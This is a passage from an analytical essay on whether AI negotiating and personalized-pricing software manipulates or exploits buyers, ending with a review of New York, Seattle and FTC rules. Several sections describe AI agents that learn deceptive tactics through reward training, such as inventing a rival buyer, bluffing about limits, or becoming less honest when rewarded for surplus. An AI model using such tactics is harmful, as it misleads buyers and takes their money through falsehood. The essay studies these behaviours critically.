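In Noggle's own account, from 1996, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Ideally, a person's beliefs are true, they attend to what matters most for the choice, and their emotions suit the situation. Under this account, lying to a buyer would be manipulation, and so would frightening them about a trivial risk.

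Nagging and emotional blackmail are harder to explain this way, because they can work without creating any false belief or unsuitable feeling. In 2025, Noggle broadened the account to cover any influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake, including the mistake of giving in against their better judgement. But people who give in to pressure aren't always making a mistake. Someone who buys a warranty to end a sales call may have sensibly decided that a free evening is worth more than the money.

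Noggle's account is more helpful with the health club. The club profited when people overestimated how often they would go, but it did not cause that mistake, so charging 59 was not manipulation. An advertisement that encouraged the mistake might be manipulative.

#### Indifference to reasons

Klenk defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person their reasons for doing so. Klenk first called this carelessness, but explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word wrongly suggested lazy people instead of clever schemers.

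We can apply the test to a message by asking whether the seller would still have chosen it if the message had not shown the buyer a good reason to buy. A shop passes if it reminds customers about an expiring warranty because they need to know, but not if it does so only because the reminder increases sales.

This account handles open manipulation well, but it also classifies much ordinary selling as manipulative. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation in this sense isn't always wrong. That is consistent, but it means we can no longer conclude that a sales tactic is objectionable just because it is manipulative.

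### Definitions written for AI

Philosophers have mostly written about human manipulators, who have intentions and attitudes. Carroll and colleagues instead describe manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Its influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them.

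Carroll and colleagues do not combine these features into a single definition, because each one causes problems. Harm, for example, has to be measured against a baseline. If a buyer willing to pay up to 80 pays 79, they are 1 better off than with no deal, but 19 worse off than at a posted price of 60. Choosing the baseline is partly a moral judgement.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, consider covertness a good proxy for manipulation but an imperfect one, because guilt trips and other emotional manipulation can be open. They would also use intent to separate systems that manipulate purposefully from those that do so incidentally.

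*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. This definition fits an assistant that claims to give neutral advice while promoting a product. It fits bargaining less well, because a buyer who knows that a chatbot represents the shop also knows that it is meant to get a high price. The chatbot could invent a rival buyer and the definition would not count this as manipulation, since the chatbot's objective was never hidden. The definition is still a useful reminder that a seller's software becomes more dangerous when it poses as the buyer's adviser.

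### Seven tactics compared

The table applies the four philosophical accounts to seven ways of tailoring an offer. The accounts were not written with bargaining software in mind, so some of the verdicts are debatable.

| Tactic | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a limit from the buyer's own offers | No | No | No | Arguably |
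| Rejecting a generous offer to suggest firmness | Partly | No | Yes, if the seller would take less | Yes |
| Raising a price because of purchased data about a bereavement | Partly | No | No | Arguably |
| Timing an offer for when the buyer is tired | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Inventing a rival buyer | Yes | Only on a broad reading | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing true arguments by their predicted effect | Partly | Usually not | Only if the selection misleads | Yes |
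| Charging a disclosed personal price | No | No | No | Arguably |

#### Where the accounts agree

Inventing a rival buyer is the clearest case of manipulation. The seller hides the truth, and the buyer may pay more because of a false belief about the competition for the item. This case is still hard to classify as manipulation under the strict version of the bypassing account, since the buyer may reason perfectly well from the false information, and that is a good reason to reject the strict version.

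All four accounts probably also condemn timing an offer for when the buyer is tired. Suppose a buyer will pay at most 800 for a holiday at noon but 950 at midnight, when they are too tired to compare prices. Although software that learns this and waits until midnight doesn't make the buyer tired, and in a sense only finds a limit that is higher at that hour, it prompts a decision that people don't usually make at midnight unprompted. It also picks that hour because the buyer will judge less well. Sending the same message at the same hour would be fine if the reason were that the buyer works late and asked for a reply then, so the message alone can't show whether the seller manipulated the buyer.

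At the other extreme, inferring a buyer's limit from their offers doesn't influence the buyer. The seller may then use the inference to choose a price, but the buyer can see the price and knows that their offers reveal something. Charging a personal price also isn't manipulation on the first three accounts if the seller says that the price is personal.

Klenk's account might count both tactics as manipulation, because a seller who picks the most profitable price isn't trying to show the buyer any reason to buy. But buyers can't decide sensibly without knowing the price, so stating it does help them act on their reasons. Either way, the accounts give little basis for objecting to these tactics as manipulation.

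A price can harm a customer even when the seller discloses how it was set. If the health club disclosed that it had used the customer's data to set its price of 59, the customer would still lose 29, because the notice would not correct their mistake about how often they would go.

#### Where they divide

Accounts of manipulation disagree about whether it is manipulative to reject a generous offer to make the price look firm, as the eBay agent learned to do. The seller hasn't lied, but Carroll and colleagues point out that people can manipulate others with the truth. In their example, someone who wants to stop a friend from boarding a plane tells the friend about real plane crashes.

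On Noggle's account, the refusal is manipulation if it tries to give the buyer a false belief about the seller's limit. But experienced bargainers expect such bluffs and use them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that trickery in games may not be wrong at all, and bluffing over a price could be seen the same way. The comparison works for two traders who both know how to haggle, but it is weaker for a shopper who doesn't realise the price is negotiable, or who assumes that a price set by a company's algorithm must be right.

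True arguments chosen for their predicted effect are another difficult case. Suppose there are ten relevant facts about a used car, and software predicts which three will most increase what a particular buyer is willing to pay. It shows a parent the car's safety record and leaves out its boot space. This may be exactly what the parent needs to know. But if the software also leaves out a failing gearbox, the parent will have a false impression of the car, even though every statement was true.

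Only the second selection is manipulative on Noggle's account, but both are on Klenk's if the software would have chosen any statement that raised the price. Klenk's verdict seems too harsh for the single conversation about safety, but there is a real risk that a system that selects arguments only by their effect will switch to bad ones when they work better. One of Cicero's filters selected messages in roughly this way, and in the earlier persuasion experiments, gains in persuasiveness tended to come with losses in accuracy.

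A tactic can be objectionable without being manipulative on most accounts. Suppose an airline buys data showing that someone's mother has just died, predicts they will book a flight without comparing prices, and charges them 600 instead of 350. The customer understands the flight, the price and their need to travel, and nobody has misled them or provoked an emotion. Even the account of manipulation as hidden influence fits awkwardly, because the hidden data affected the airline's price, not the customer's reasoning about it.

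It would be different if the company used the same data to choose its words. An undertaker's chatbot might tell a grieving daughter that her mother deserved the best, to sell her a more expensive coffin. Noggle's account gives grounds to object to the suggestion that a cheaper coffin would show less love, but not to the grief itself, which is a suitable emotion after a death.

Most people would probably find the airline's price offensive too. One possible explanation is Sophie Gibert's argument that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If she is correct, we can criticise the airline without stretching the meaning of manipulation. It may have violated the customer's privacy or taken unfair advantage of them, neither of which requires manipulation.

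### Manipulation without a manipulative plan

A human seller who invents a rival buyer normally knows that the rival doesn't exist, but an agent trained only to maximise surplus may learn to make the same claim without representing it as false or representing the buyer as believing it. For example, an agent with no information about other buyers might be able to end a message with either "Take your time" or "Someone else is interested". If the first ending leads to an average price of 60 in training and the second to an average of 68, reinforcement learning will make the second more common.

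Whether this agent intends to mislead depends on the definition of intent. Carroll and colleagues describe one, proposed by Hal Ashton, in which a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The agent could have chosen the other message, and it benefits from the higher price. It may also foresee that price, because many agents learn to estimate the reward each action will bring. But it need not foresee the false belief that produces the higher price, so under this definition it can intend to earn more without intending to deceive.

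Requiring intent would therefore excuse some of the most effective manipulation and make manipulation hard to prove. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way of measuring intent, and that an agent's model of the world is often implicit and hard to inspect. But ignoring intent would count accidents as manipulation. During training, an agent tries many actions at random, and one of them may mislead someone. It would be odd to treat that action like a tactic the agent uses whenever doing so helps it.

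*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* draws a better distinction, between accidental and non-accidental influence. The message about a rival became common because of its effect on buyers, so its influence is not accidental, regardless of what the agent represents internally.

Researchers could test this by training the same agent with simulated buyers who can check whether a rival exists. If the false claims disappear, the agent had been making them because buyers believed them. Carroll and colleagues describe a related idea from Kenton and co-authors, who define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A finished policy may no longer learn. In that case, the adaptation to people's weaknesses happened during training, which the company controlled.

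We already accept that people can manipulate others without consciously planning to. The philosopher Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and this seems to be why she sends them, although she doesn't consciously intend it. Marcia Baron argues that, for manipulation, it is enough to aim to get someone to do what one wants and to be reckless about how. Young children can also be manipulative before they can form complicated plans.

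People who think that manipulation requires a mind could still blame the company that trained the software, under any of several views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the view that technology can manipulate in a looser sense, and the view that an algorithm manipulates when its designer took too little care to prevent it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking for intention in the designers, the product or the user, or else asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases. These views differ over whether to call the software a manipulator.

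The harm in the example of the invented rival was easy to foresee. A company gives an agent a strong incentive to make false claims if it rewards the agent only for surplus, lets it write freely and doesn't check whether what it writes is true. Ignorance is an even weaker excuse given the earlier experiments, in which models became less honest after training on surplus.

Klenk's account implies more broadly that machines may be unable to avoid manipulation. Klenk argued that most AI systems couldn't understand causes, and so could hardly aim to reveal people's reasons to them. This argument is less persuasive now that language models can discuss a buyer's needs and explain why a product does or doesn't meet them. But a model that can give people good reasons doesn't necessarily choose its messages for that purpose, and it has no incentive to if its reward depends only on the price.

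Changing the reward or the simulated buyer would change what the agent learns. Carroll and colleagues discuss designing systems to ignore some of their effects on people, for example by training them as if their outputs could not change certain parts of a person's mind. A bargaining agent trained with buyers whose limits are fixed can learn to find those limits, but it gets no reward for raising them. Many of the language-model experiments used roughly this kind of buyer. Training with such buyers doesn't prevent bluffing, because the agent can still profit from changing what they believe about the seller's limit.

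### What prediction does and doesn't make wrong

Prediction alone can't be manipulation, because it doesn't influence anyone. A seller who acts on a prediction can still harm a buyer, by taking more of the buyer's surplus or by charging them more because of their own mistake. These harms may make a price unfair, but the seller can cause them without interfering with the buyer's judgement.

In the strongest cases of manipulation, the tactic also leads the buyer to misjudge what the deal is worth to them or what their alternatives are, and the seller or its training selected the tactic because it has that effect. We can check for misjudgment by asking what limit the buyer would have set if they were rested and knew the relevant facts. That limit would probably have been lower in the cases of the invented rival and the midnight offer, but usually the same when the seller inferred it from the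 buyer's own offers.

Some cases remain uncertain. A bluff about the seller's limit doesn't change the buyer's limit, so whether it is wrong depends more on whether both sides expect bluffing and can bluff themselves. The health club's customer would have set a lower limit if they had known how rarely they would go, but the club did not cause the mistake. The club's conduct is harder to defend if it discovers that most of its profit comes from such customers and starts sending offers in early January, when people are most optimistic about exercise. It is then seeking out people who are likely to make the mistake, even if its offers are entirely true.

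Prediction can also make manipulation profitable. Suppose a seller earns 40 per buyer when it is honest. If it invents a rival buyer, three buyers in ten believe the lie and pay 20 more, but a quarter of the other seven leave without buying. Lying to everyone gains 6 per buyer on average and loses 7, so the seller does better to be honest. If software can predict who will believe the lie, the seller can tell it only to them and keep the full 6. The people most likely to recognise the lie and warn others would then never hear it.

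## Whether greater-than-human skill changes what is permissible

Good negotiators have always read the people they bargain with. A car dealer notices which model a couple keeps going back to, and a landlord can tell that a tenant needs the flat this week. If that is acceptable, it isn't obvious why it would be wrong for software to do it better. In *Will Pricing Algorithms Spell the End of the Fair Market Price?* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Alexandra Frye, who fears personalized pricing, describes hearing this argument from a husband who negotiates for a living and sees pricing algorithms as ordinary market behaviour.

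The argument has three premises:

1. People may read their counterparts and tailor their offers to what they find.
2. An AI negotiator does the same thing, only better.
3. If it is permissible to do something, it is permissible to do it better.

If all three claims are true, the AI negotiator does nothing wrong by reading the other party and tailoring its approach to them. The argument does not justify inventing a rival buyer, which is wrong however skilled the negotiator is.

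The third premise often holds. A blackjack player who counts cards is only playing more skillfully than others, and few people outside the casino would call that wrong. But consider a village that can let anyone fish in its lake with a rod because rods catch few fish. A boat that emptied the lake in an afternoon would also only be catching fish, but nobody would think the old permission covered it. Whether skill matters therefore depends on why people allowed the practice. In negotiation, writers on ethics have worked this out most fully for bluffing.

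### What the rules of bluffing assume

In a much-discussed 1968 article, Albert Carr compared business to poker, writing that it has "the impersonal character of a game" (quoted in Lee, *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*). Nobody thinks less of a poker player for hiding a strong hand, and Carr thought nobody should think less of a businessperson for similar tactics. Lee points out in *The Poker Analogy (Carr)* that we first need to know what makes bluffing acceptable in poker, and then whether business shares it. Bluffing is probably acceptable in poker because everyone at the table knows the rules and has chosen to play.

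Carson (1993), in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, gives a narrower defence. Suppose a house seller tells a buyer that $90,000 is their lowest price, when they would accept $80,000. Carson argues that this usually isn't a lie, because people bargaining don't normally guarantee the truth of such claims. But he thinks the bluff is usually permissible only if the seller has good reason to believe that the buyer is misstating their position too. The reasoning resembles self-defence, and it doesn't justify taking advantage of an unusually honest or naive buyer.

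Carson knows of no serious argument that keeping one's limit secret is wrong, and notes that successful bargainers have to do it. A buyer who says nothing about their limit has therefore given the seller no excuse to bluff.

American legal ethics rules make a similar distinction. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person while representing a client. As Todd explains for lawyers in Washington, D.C., an official comment adds that estimates of price or value, and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. A lawyer may therefore say that a client won't take less than $90,000 when the client would take $80,000, but may not say that someone else has offered $90,000 when no one has.

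Carson once encountered the forbidden kind of claim while haggling over a used car. The salesman crossed the showroom to talk to a colleague. The colleague then dialled a number, the phone on the salesman's desk rang, and the salesman answered it and pretended to take a $3,500 offer from a rival buyer.

The rule applies to lawyers and rests on the conventions of professional negotiators. The Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Ethics Question of the Month July 2020* (2020) describes the Texas version as giving some leeway in negotiations between attorneys. The rule is weak support for letting a company's software bluff a shopper.

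Sherwood, in *A Lie Is a Lie* (2021), rejects even these limited permissions, arguing that lying in business negotiations is no less wrong than lying elsewhere. Sherwood reasons that if both sides had silently agreed to allow lies, they could say so aloud without changing anything, but a negotiation that began that way would lose nearly all its meaning. This seems too strong, because people can agree that some claims, such as those about limits, may be false and still learn a lot from the conversation.

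Sherwood is more convincing in denying that everyone has in fact agreed, because the fact that many people use a tactic doesn't show that their counterparts have accepted it. Lying is certainly common. In one experiment Sherwood cites, 96 business students negotiated to buy a component they knew would be obsolete in three years. When the supplier asked how long the contract was likely to last, 55% lied, 43% concealed the truth and 2% told it. But the contract's likely length was a material fact, so the students went well beyond what Rule 4.1 or Carson would allow.

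Another defence of bluffing doesn't depend on consent. Someone who knowingly enters a negotiation takes on the risk of being bluffed, provided it is fair to leave that risk with them. It may be fair because neither side can safely reveal its limit first, and bluffing lets both protect themselves while they look for a deal.

### When only one side can play

These permissions all depend on what the other side knows or does. In *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier*, Dees and Cramton (1991) explicitly ground the duty to be honest in trust that others will follow the same rules, so the duty weakens when there is no basis for that trust.

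Greater skill at reading people can therefore make some bluffs impermissible. Suppose 70% of a shop's customers bluff about the most they will pay. A salesperson who can't tell which ones has some reason to think that any given customer is bluffing. Now suppose software sorts the customers into two groups. In the larger group, which contains two-thirds of them, 95% bluff, and in the smaller group only 20% do. On Carson's view, the shop no longer has an excuse for bluffing the smaller group, because the software it uses to set prices gives it good reason to think those customers are honest.

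Unequal skill also weakens the argument that bluffing protects both sides. Suppose a seller would accept 40 and a buyer would pay 80. If each detects the other's bluffs equally well, they might settle at 60. But if an AI negotiating for the seller infers the buyer's limit despite the buyer's bluffs, and the buyer believes the AI's false claim that the seller needs at least 70, splitting the apparent gain evenly gives a price of 75. The buyer's surplus then falls from 20 to 5.

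A bluff can harm buyers even if they don't believe it. Carson observes that people may briefly panic at a false claim and make a rash offer, or reveal in their reply how badly they want a deal. Software could record and compare thousands of these reactions, including some that a salesperson might miss.

But none of this counts against merely inferring the most a buyer will pay. The inference deceives nobody, so it needs no special permission, and although buyers may hide their limit, they have no obvious right to succeed.

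### The same skill in a single person

Frye imagines two visits to a market stall. On the first, the vendor sizes up a tourist and opens with a high price. The vendor knows more about costs, but the tourist knows more about their own finances and tastes, and both understand the signals of haggling. On the second visit, the vendor already knows the tourist's income, hotel and past purchases, and that the tourist will pay extra to avoid an argument. If the tourist walks away, the next vendor has the same information and quotes the same price.

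We can test how much of this is about skill by considering one human stallholder who can work out anyone's limit almost exactly after a few minutes of conversation.

This stallholder can see the customer's position, but the customer can't see the stallholder's. Most people would find that unnerving and might send a friend to bargain for them, but few would say the stallholder had a duty to guess badly. They would object if the stallholder had bribed a hotel clerk for the guest list, even if the resulting estimate was less accurate. Much of what is disturbing about Frye's second vendor seems to be the source of its information rather than how accurately the vendor uses it.

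It is also hard for customers to learn from their mistakes or to retaliate. Someone who buys a car every eight years may buy seven in their life, while a dealer may sell seven in a week. This imbalance is old, and a gifted human negotiator would make it worse in the same way. Software goes further because what it learns from one customer can immediately change how it treats all the others. Customers also lose one way to retaliate, since their anger can upset a salesperson but not a chatbot. The closest human case is a travelling trader who never visits the same town twice, and people have good reason to be wary of such traders.

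Customers can respond, though, by leaving bad reviews or sharing tips, as one user of a shop's haggling chatbot expected people to do. This objection is therefore strongest when people can't tell that they got a bad deal.

The comparison fails when the same system bargains with everyone at once, which no human could do. Suppose a customer values a lamp at 80 and every other stall sells it for 60. The gifted stallholder can't charge more than about 60, however well they read the customer, because the customer can buy the lamp next door. But if every stall uses the same software and charges 79, the customer can't find a lower price elsewhere. The customer's gain from the purchase falls from about 20 to 1, even though the seller's skill is the same.

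Widespread skill alone would not produce this result. If the stalls compete, one could win the sale by asking 75, another could undercut it by asking 70, and so on. Alexei Marcoux has argued that competition undermines price discrimination in roughly this way. Steinberg (2019), in *Big Data and Personalized Pricing*, replies that only sellers with market power can personalize prices, and that such sellers have little incentive to undercut each other. The reply is convincing for a few large companies with distinctive products, but less so for a row of stalls selling identical lamps. Those stalls would all ask 79 only if something stopped them competing, such as a software supplier that set prices for all of them. Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, also find that whether personalized prices help or harm consumers depends on market conditions.

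A shared system also repeats its errors. A customer whom one salesperson wrongly assumes is rich can try another shop, but if every shop relies on the same mistaken estimate, the customer will face it everywhere and may never find out why prices seem so high.

The claim that a permissible practice remains permissible when done more skillfully is fairly plausible for one skilled bargainer among many. It fails when the practice was allowed partly because people could go elsewhere, and a new AI system removes that option.

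### Unfair prices without manipulation

An offer that meets none of the definitions of manipulation can still be unfair. In the 1996 book *Exploitation*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argues that one person can take unfair advantage of another even in a deal that both agree to and benefit from. For Wertheimer, a fair price is roughly the price a competitive market would produce, because there a seller can't take special advantage of a particular buyer's weaknesses.

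This helps explain what is wrong with the airline that charges a bereaved passenger 600 instead of 350. If the passenger would have paid 1,000 to get to the funeral, they are better off with the ticket than without it. But if competing airlines that knew nothing of the death would have charged 350, the airline has gained 250 from the passenger's grief. A human travel agent who knew of the death and did the same would be just as guilty. Greater skill doesn't change the standard, but it lets a seller find many more such weaknesses, including ones the buyer has told nobody about.

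The standard is harder to apply to a second-hand guitar with no close substitute, because it may have no clear competitive price. It is also debatable whether loving the guitar is a weakness. A seller who charges an enthusiast more takes advantage of that enthusiasm, but not of distress or a lack of alternatives.

Defenders of price discrimination find personalized prices less objectionable. Steinberg describes a shop that sells milk for $5 to Bill, who would pay $20. Alex would pay only $4, so he doesn't buy any. If the shop personalizes its prices, Bill pays $20, Alex pays $4, and the shop takes in $24 instead of $5. Steinberg reports Juan Elegido's argument that Bill's agreement to pay $20 is evidence that the milk was worth that much to him. On Elegido's view, complaining about Alex's price would be like complaining that the shopkeeper had given Alex a $16 present. Steinberg replies that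 a shop's discount, unlike a friend's present, looks like favoring one customer over another.

Personalized prices make the gains more equal here only by making Bill worse off. At $5, Bill gained $15 from the milk and Alex gained nothing, whereas with personalized prices neither gains anything. Alex now has milk but paid the full $4 it was worth to them. A price of $3 would have left Alex $1 better off.

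The argument that personalized prices help the poor depends on sellers charging poorer buyers less than the most they would pay. A seller who charges every buyer that maximum gives poorer buyers access to more goods but leaves them no surplus. A program trained solely to maximise profit would charge them less only by accident or under competition.

A more promising defence would apply to a negotiator that sets prices by what people can afford and leaves them with some of the gain. Mazrekaj, Verhagen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Price Personalization Ethically Outperform Unitary Pricing?*, re-examined a model by Coker and Izaret in which personalized prices were ethically better than a single price. They found that the result depended on the model's numerical inputs and weakened once they counted the harms of surveillance and of feeling unfairly treated. The defence therefore needs evidence,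 in each case, about who pays less.

#### What Steinberg thinks is wrong

Steinberg accepts that personalized prices may increase total welfare, but argues that they defeat part of the purpose of markets, which is to let people get what they need and still have money left over to spend on new interests. If every seller charges each buyer the most that buyer can bear, shopping around is pointless and nobody has money left over.

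Strictly, this argument applies only to a market with near-perfect prediction and almost no competition. ZipRecruiter's predictions were far less exact, so its customers would have kept much of their gain from the purchase even without the cap on prices. Steinberg's reasoning still explains why better prediction is worrying even if no single sale is outrageous, since each improvement can take a little more of the gain buyers would have kept.

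A milder objection is that a shop which secretly personalizes prices competes unfairly for the surplus, because its customers don't know they are competing. The shop could answer this objection by telling them, but Steinberg thinks openness would reveal a further problem. He imagines a message telling Bill that a set of DVDs costs $40 because that is the most he would pay, and that Alex will pay $16. The message is honest, but it shows that the shop doesn't treat the two as equals.

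The offence may depend partly on why the prices differ. Steinberg notes that people readily accept discounts for pensioners, since everyone can see who gets them and why. Bill might mind less if the message said that people on low incomes pay $16. Lyons and Sugden (2021), in *Transactional fairness and pricing practices in consumer markets*, judge fairness by how a seller deals with the individual buyer. By that standard, the benefit to Alex wouldn't be enough to justify the shop's treatment of Bill.

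### Who receives the gain

So far the gain has gone to a company, but a tenant could use the same skill. Suppose a tenant's software correctly infers that a large property company would rather take 900 a month than leave a flat empty, and gets the rent down from 1,000. Hardly anyone would call this exploitation, although the software modelled the landlord as closely as any company's software might. The property company can afford the loss, has other tenants and could buy similar software. The same bargain would look much worse if the landlord were a widow who depended on the rent and didn't know what the flat was worth.

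People seem to care who benefits. In the Osaka experiment, students accepted nearly all of an AI's unequal offers when another student might receive its earnings. The identity of the beneficiary can change how unfair a price is, but it gives an agent no new right to deceive. Sherwood rejects the argument that a negotiator's duty to their client or employer justifies lying, along with the other special excuses for business. Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer from inventing another bidder, even when the lawyer knows that the client badly needs the money.

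### An AI that bargains for itself

Today's bargaining agents work for someone else. An AI that could own property and had interests of its own might bargain for itself, and its gains would then matter morally in a way that a tool's don't. It might also have a better claim to Carson's excuse of self-defence when people bluffed it.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a case for letting AI systems bargain in this way in their 2024 paper *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that an AI without legal rights and the people who control it may each have reason to attack first. If the AI could make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, both sides could expect to profit from years of trade and would have more to lose from a fight.

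This argument is about safety, not fair prices. It requires both sides to gain from trade, but not equally, and it doesn't imply that an AI deserves whatever it can win. A large gap in bargaining skill could undermine the argument. Suppose trade produces a gain of 100 a year, and people could seize the AI's property for a single gain of 30, which would end the trade. If the two sides split the gains from trade evenly, people gain 50 a year, so seizing the property would leave them worse off within a year. If the AI's skill wins it 98 of every 100, people gain only 2 a year, and they would need 15 years of trade to match what they could seize at once. An AI in that position would have a selfish reason to leave its human partners a larger share.

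*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, starts from the interests of AI systems and considers minds that could get far more wellbeing than humans do from the same resources. Such minds, if they existed, could have a strong moral claim to a large share of the world's wealth. That claim would rest on how much they could benefit, so a brilliant negotiator that felt nothing wouldn't have it. The paper is about how humans and digital minds could both do well, and its argument doesn't establish that either may keep whatever it can win by bargaining.

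*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* warns that an AI's consent may not protect its interests if someone has designed it to agree. Skill at reading other people's limits does not protect the AI from this, because a company could train it to predict the lowest wage that any human worker would accept and also train it to work for nothing itself.

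## Laws, procedures and agents that protect the human side

Rules that protect people from a better-informed negotiator can restrict the data it uses, the offers it makes, the ways it influences people or the procedure for reaching a deal. Whichever of these a rule restricts, a seller who knows the most a buyer will pay usually has another way to gain.

| What the rule restricts | Example | What the seller can still do |
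|---|---|---|
| Data | No use of browsing history to set prices | Learn the buyer's limit from how they bargain |
| Offers | The same price for every customer | Raise that price for everyone |
| Influence | No false deadlines or invented rivals | Charge just below the buyer's limit |
| Procedure | The buyer makes a single, final offer | Refuse to deal on those terms |

People can also protect themselves, by hiding information or by sending software of their own to do the bargaining.

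### American pricing laws

Since 10 November 2025, New York State has required businesses that use an algorithm and a customer's data to set a price to display the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The penalty can be up to $1,000 per violation.

In June 2026 the state legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would replace this notice with a ban. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), businesses could no longer use data such as purchase history, location or income to set individual prices. Prices that change for everyone would remain legal, but businesses would have to give notice if an algorithm changes them more than once a day. The penalty for a first violation would rise to $5,000. Each later violation would cost up to $20,000, or the profit from the violation if that is larger.

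Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, because lawmakers removed a clause that let customers sue. The American Economic Liberties Project's *NY’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026) urges Governor Kathy Hochul to restore the clause by amendment. Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026) reports that the Act was still unsigned on 13 November and that some supporters feared Hochul would sign it but weaken its wording. She has until 31 December to decide. The ban would start 180 days after the Act became law, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026).

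Seattle's ban is narrower but already law. Mayor Katie Wilson signed it on 5 October 2026, and it applies to large grocery retailers, both online and in shops. They may not manipulate prices using information such as browsing history, employment status and conversations with chatbots (Lynch, 2026, *Seattle Mayor Wilson signs first-of-its-kind grocery pricing law*). Coupons and openly advertised discounts for groups such as veterans remain legal.

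The New York City Council passed a broader ban on 12 November, by 44 votes to 5. In early December, intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) still showed the bill on the mayor's desk. Under the city's charter, a bill that the mayor neither signs nor vetoes within 30 days becomes law anyway, and this one would take effect a year later. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill* (2026) sets out the exceptions:

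- Loyalty programmes that customers choose to join may base discounts on past purchases, but may not combine that history with other personal data.
- Businesses may give discounts to groups such as veterans and teachers if customers volunteer their status. The business may not infer it.
- Insurance and pricing based on credit reports fall outside the ban.

The bill would also let customers ask what personal data a business considered in setting a price and how it used the data, which is much more than New York State's notice reveals.

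The city's bill may also cover bargaining software, though its drafters seem to have had posted prices in mind. It defines surveillance pricing as pricing set at least partly by an algorithm that uses personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same thing. Personal data is anything that could reasonably be linked to a particular customer or device, which seems to include a customer's offers to a haggling chatbot. None of the exceptions above clearly covers bargaining. If a court read the bill this way, a shop's chatbot could haggle only if it ignored what each customer said.

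Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey also ban surveillance pricing, though Maryland's ban applies to groceries. In *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, Schwartz (2026) urged lawmakers to do the same, but Smalley's November list of states with bans does not include California.

The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy closer to New York State's existing law. Its 19 August draft, *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), explains how the agency would apply an existing prohibition on unfair or deceptive practices. The agency concedes that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances, as InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026) notes.

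If customers reasonably expect a price not to depend on their data, a business would have to disclose that the price does depend on it, on what basis, and what types of data it uses. Telling customers only that a price is "exclusive" would probably mislead them. Explaining that the business estimated the price from purchases on the same account might be enough. The comment period closed on 25 September, and no final version had appeared by mid-November.

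### Whether a notice is enough

There is very little evidence on whether notices change prices. The American Prospect's *New York City Wants to End Surveillance Pricing* (2026) asserts that New York's notices have shown surveillance pricing to be everywhere and have done nothing to curb it, but this is a journalist's judgement rather than a measurement. Notices are also a poor guide to how common the practice is, because a cautious company may post one even where personal data barely affects its prices. The retail analyst Neil Saunders, interviewed in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), thinks personalized pricing is not yet widespread among mainstream retailers.

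A better test would measure how much prices for identical items varied among customers within New York and within a neighbouring state, before and after the notices began.

New York's required notice will probably have little effect on shoppers. Its wording is the same whether the data raised or lowered the price, so neither a shopper quoted 80 nor one quoted 40 can tell from it whether to look elsewhere. The notice might even discourage some people from haggling, since Shen and Jin found that people push back less against an algorithm's price than a person's.

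Notices may do more good by helping journalists and regulators decide which companies to investigate. The prospect of bad publicity may also restrain companies.

Supporters of a ban argue that some prices are unfair however openly a company explains them. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, told the New York City Council that using people's personal information to set prices is exploitation and should be illegal. The FTC gives an example that supports this argument, in which a ride-hailing company infers from a customer's data that they have a medical emergency and charges more for the trip to a medical facility. Even if the passenger learns why the fare is high, they still have to make the trip. In a footnote, the FTC declines for now to say whether a fully disclosed price can still be unfair.

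Opponents of bans worry most about discounts. The technology trade group NetChoice (2026) told the council that its bill would cover the everyday personalized discounts that make groceries cheaper. The business group Partnership for New York City argued in *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* that legal risk would discourage companies from offering even the discounts that the bill allows. Both groups were testifying about an earlier version, and the bill that passed lists permitted discounts. The concern about legal risk is still reasonable, particularly where individual customers can sue.

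In August, GeekWire's *Seattle weighs ban on surveillance pricing at grocery stores* described a draft of Seattle's law that would let customers sue. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, defended this provision by arguing that officials can bring only so many cases. Seattle's council staff had warned that the City Attorney's Office might not have the capacity to investigate thoroughly, though the office disagreed. The staff also found it hard to tell whether limiting personalized discounts would raise shoppers' costs overall.

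#### Allowing discounts but not increases

As a compromise, industry groups suggested letting grocers use personal data to lower prices but not to raise them. Gedye objected that retailers would then inflate their list prices and give each customer a discount based on what that customer would pay.

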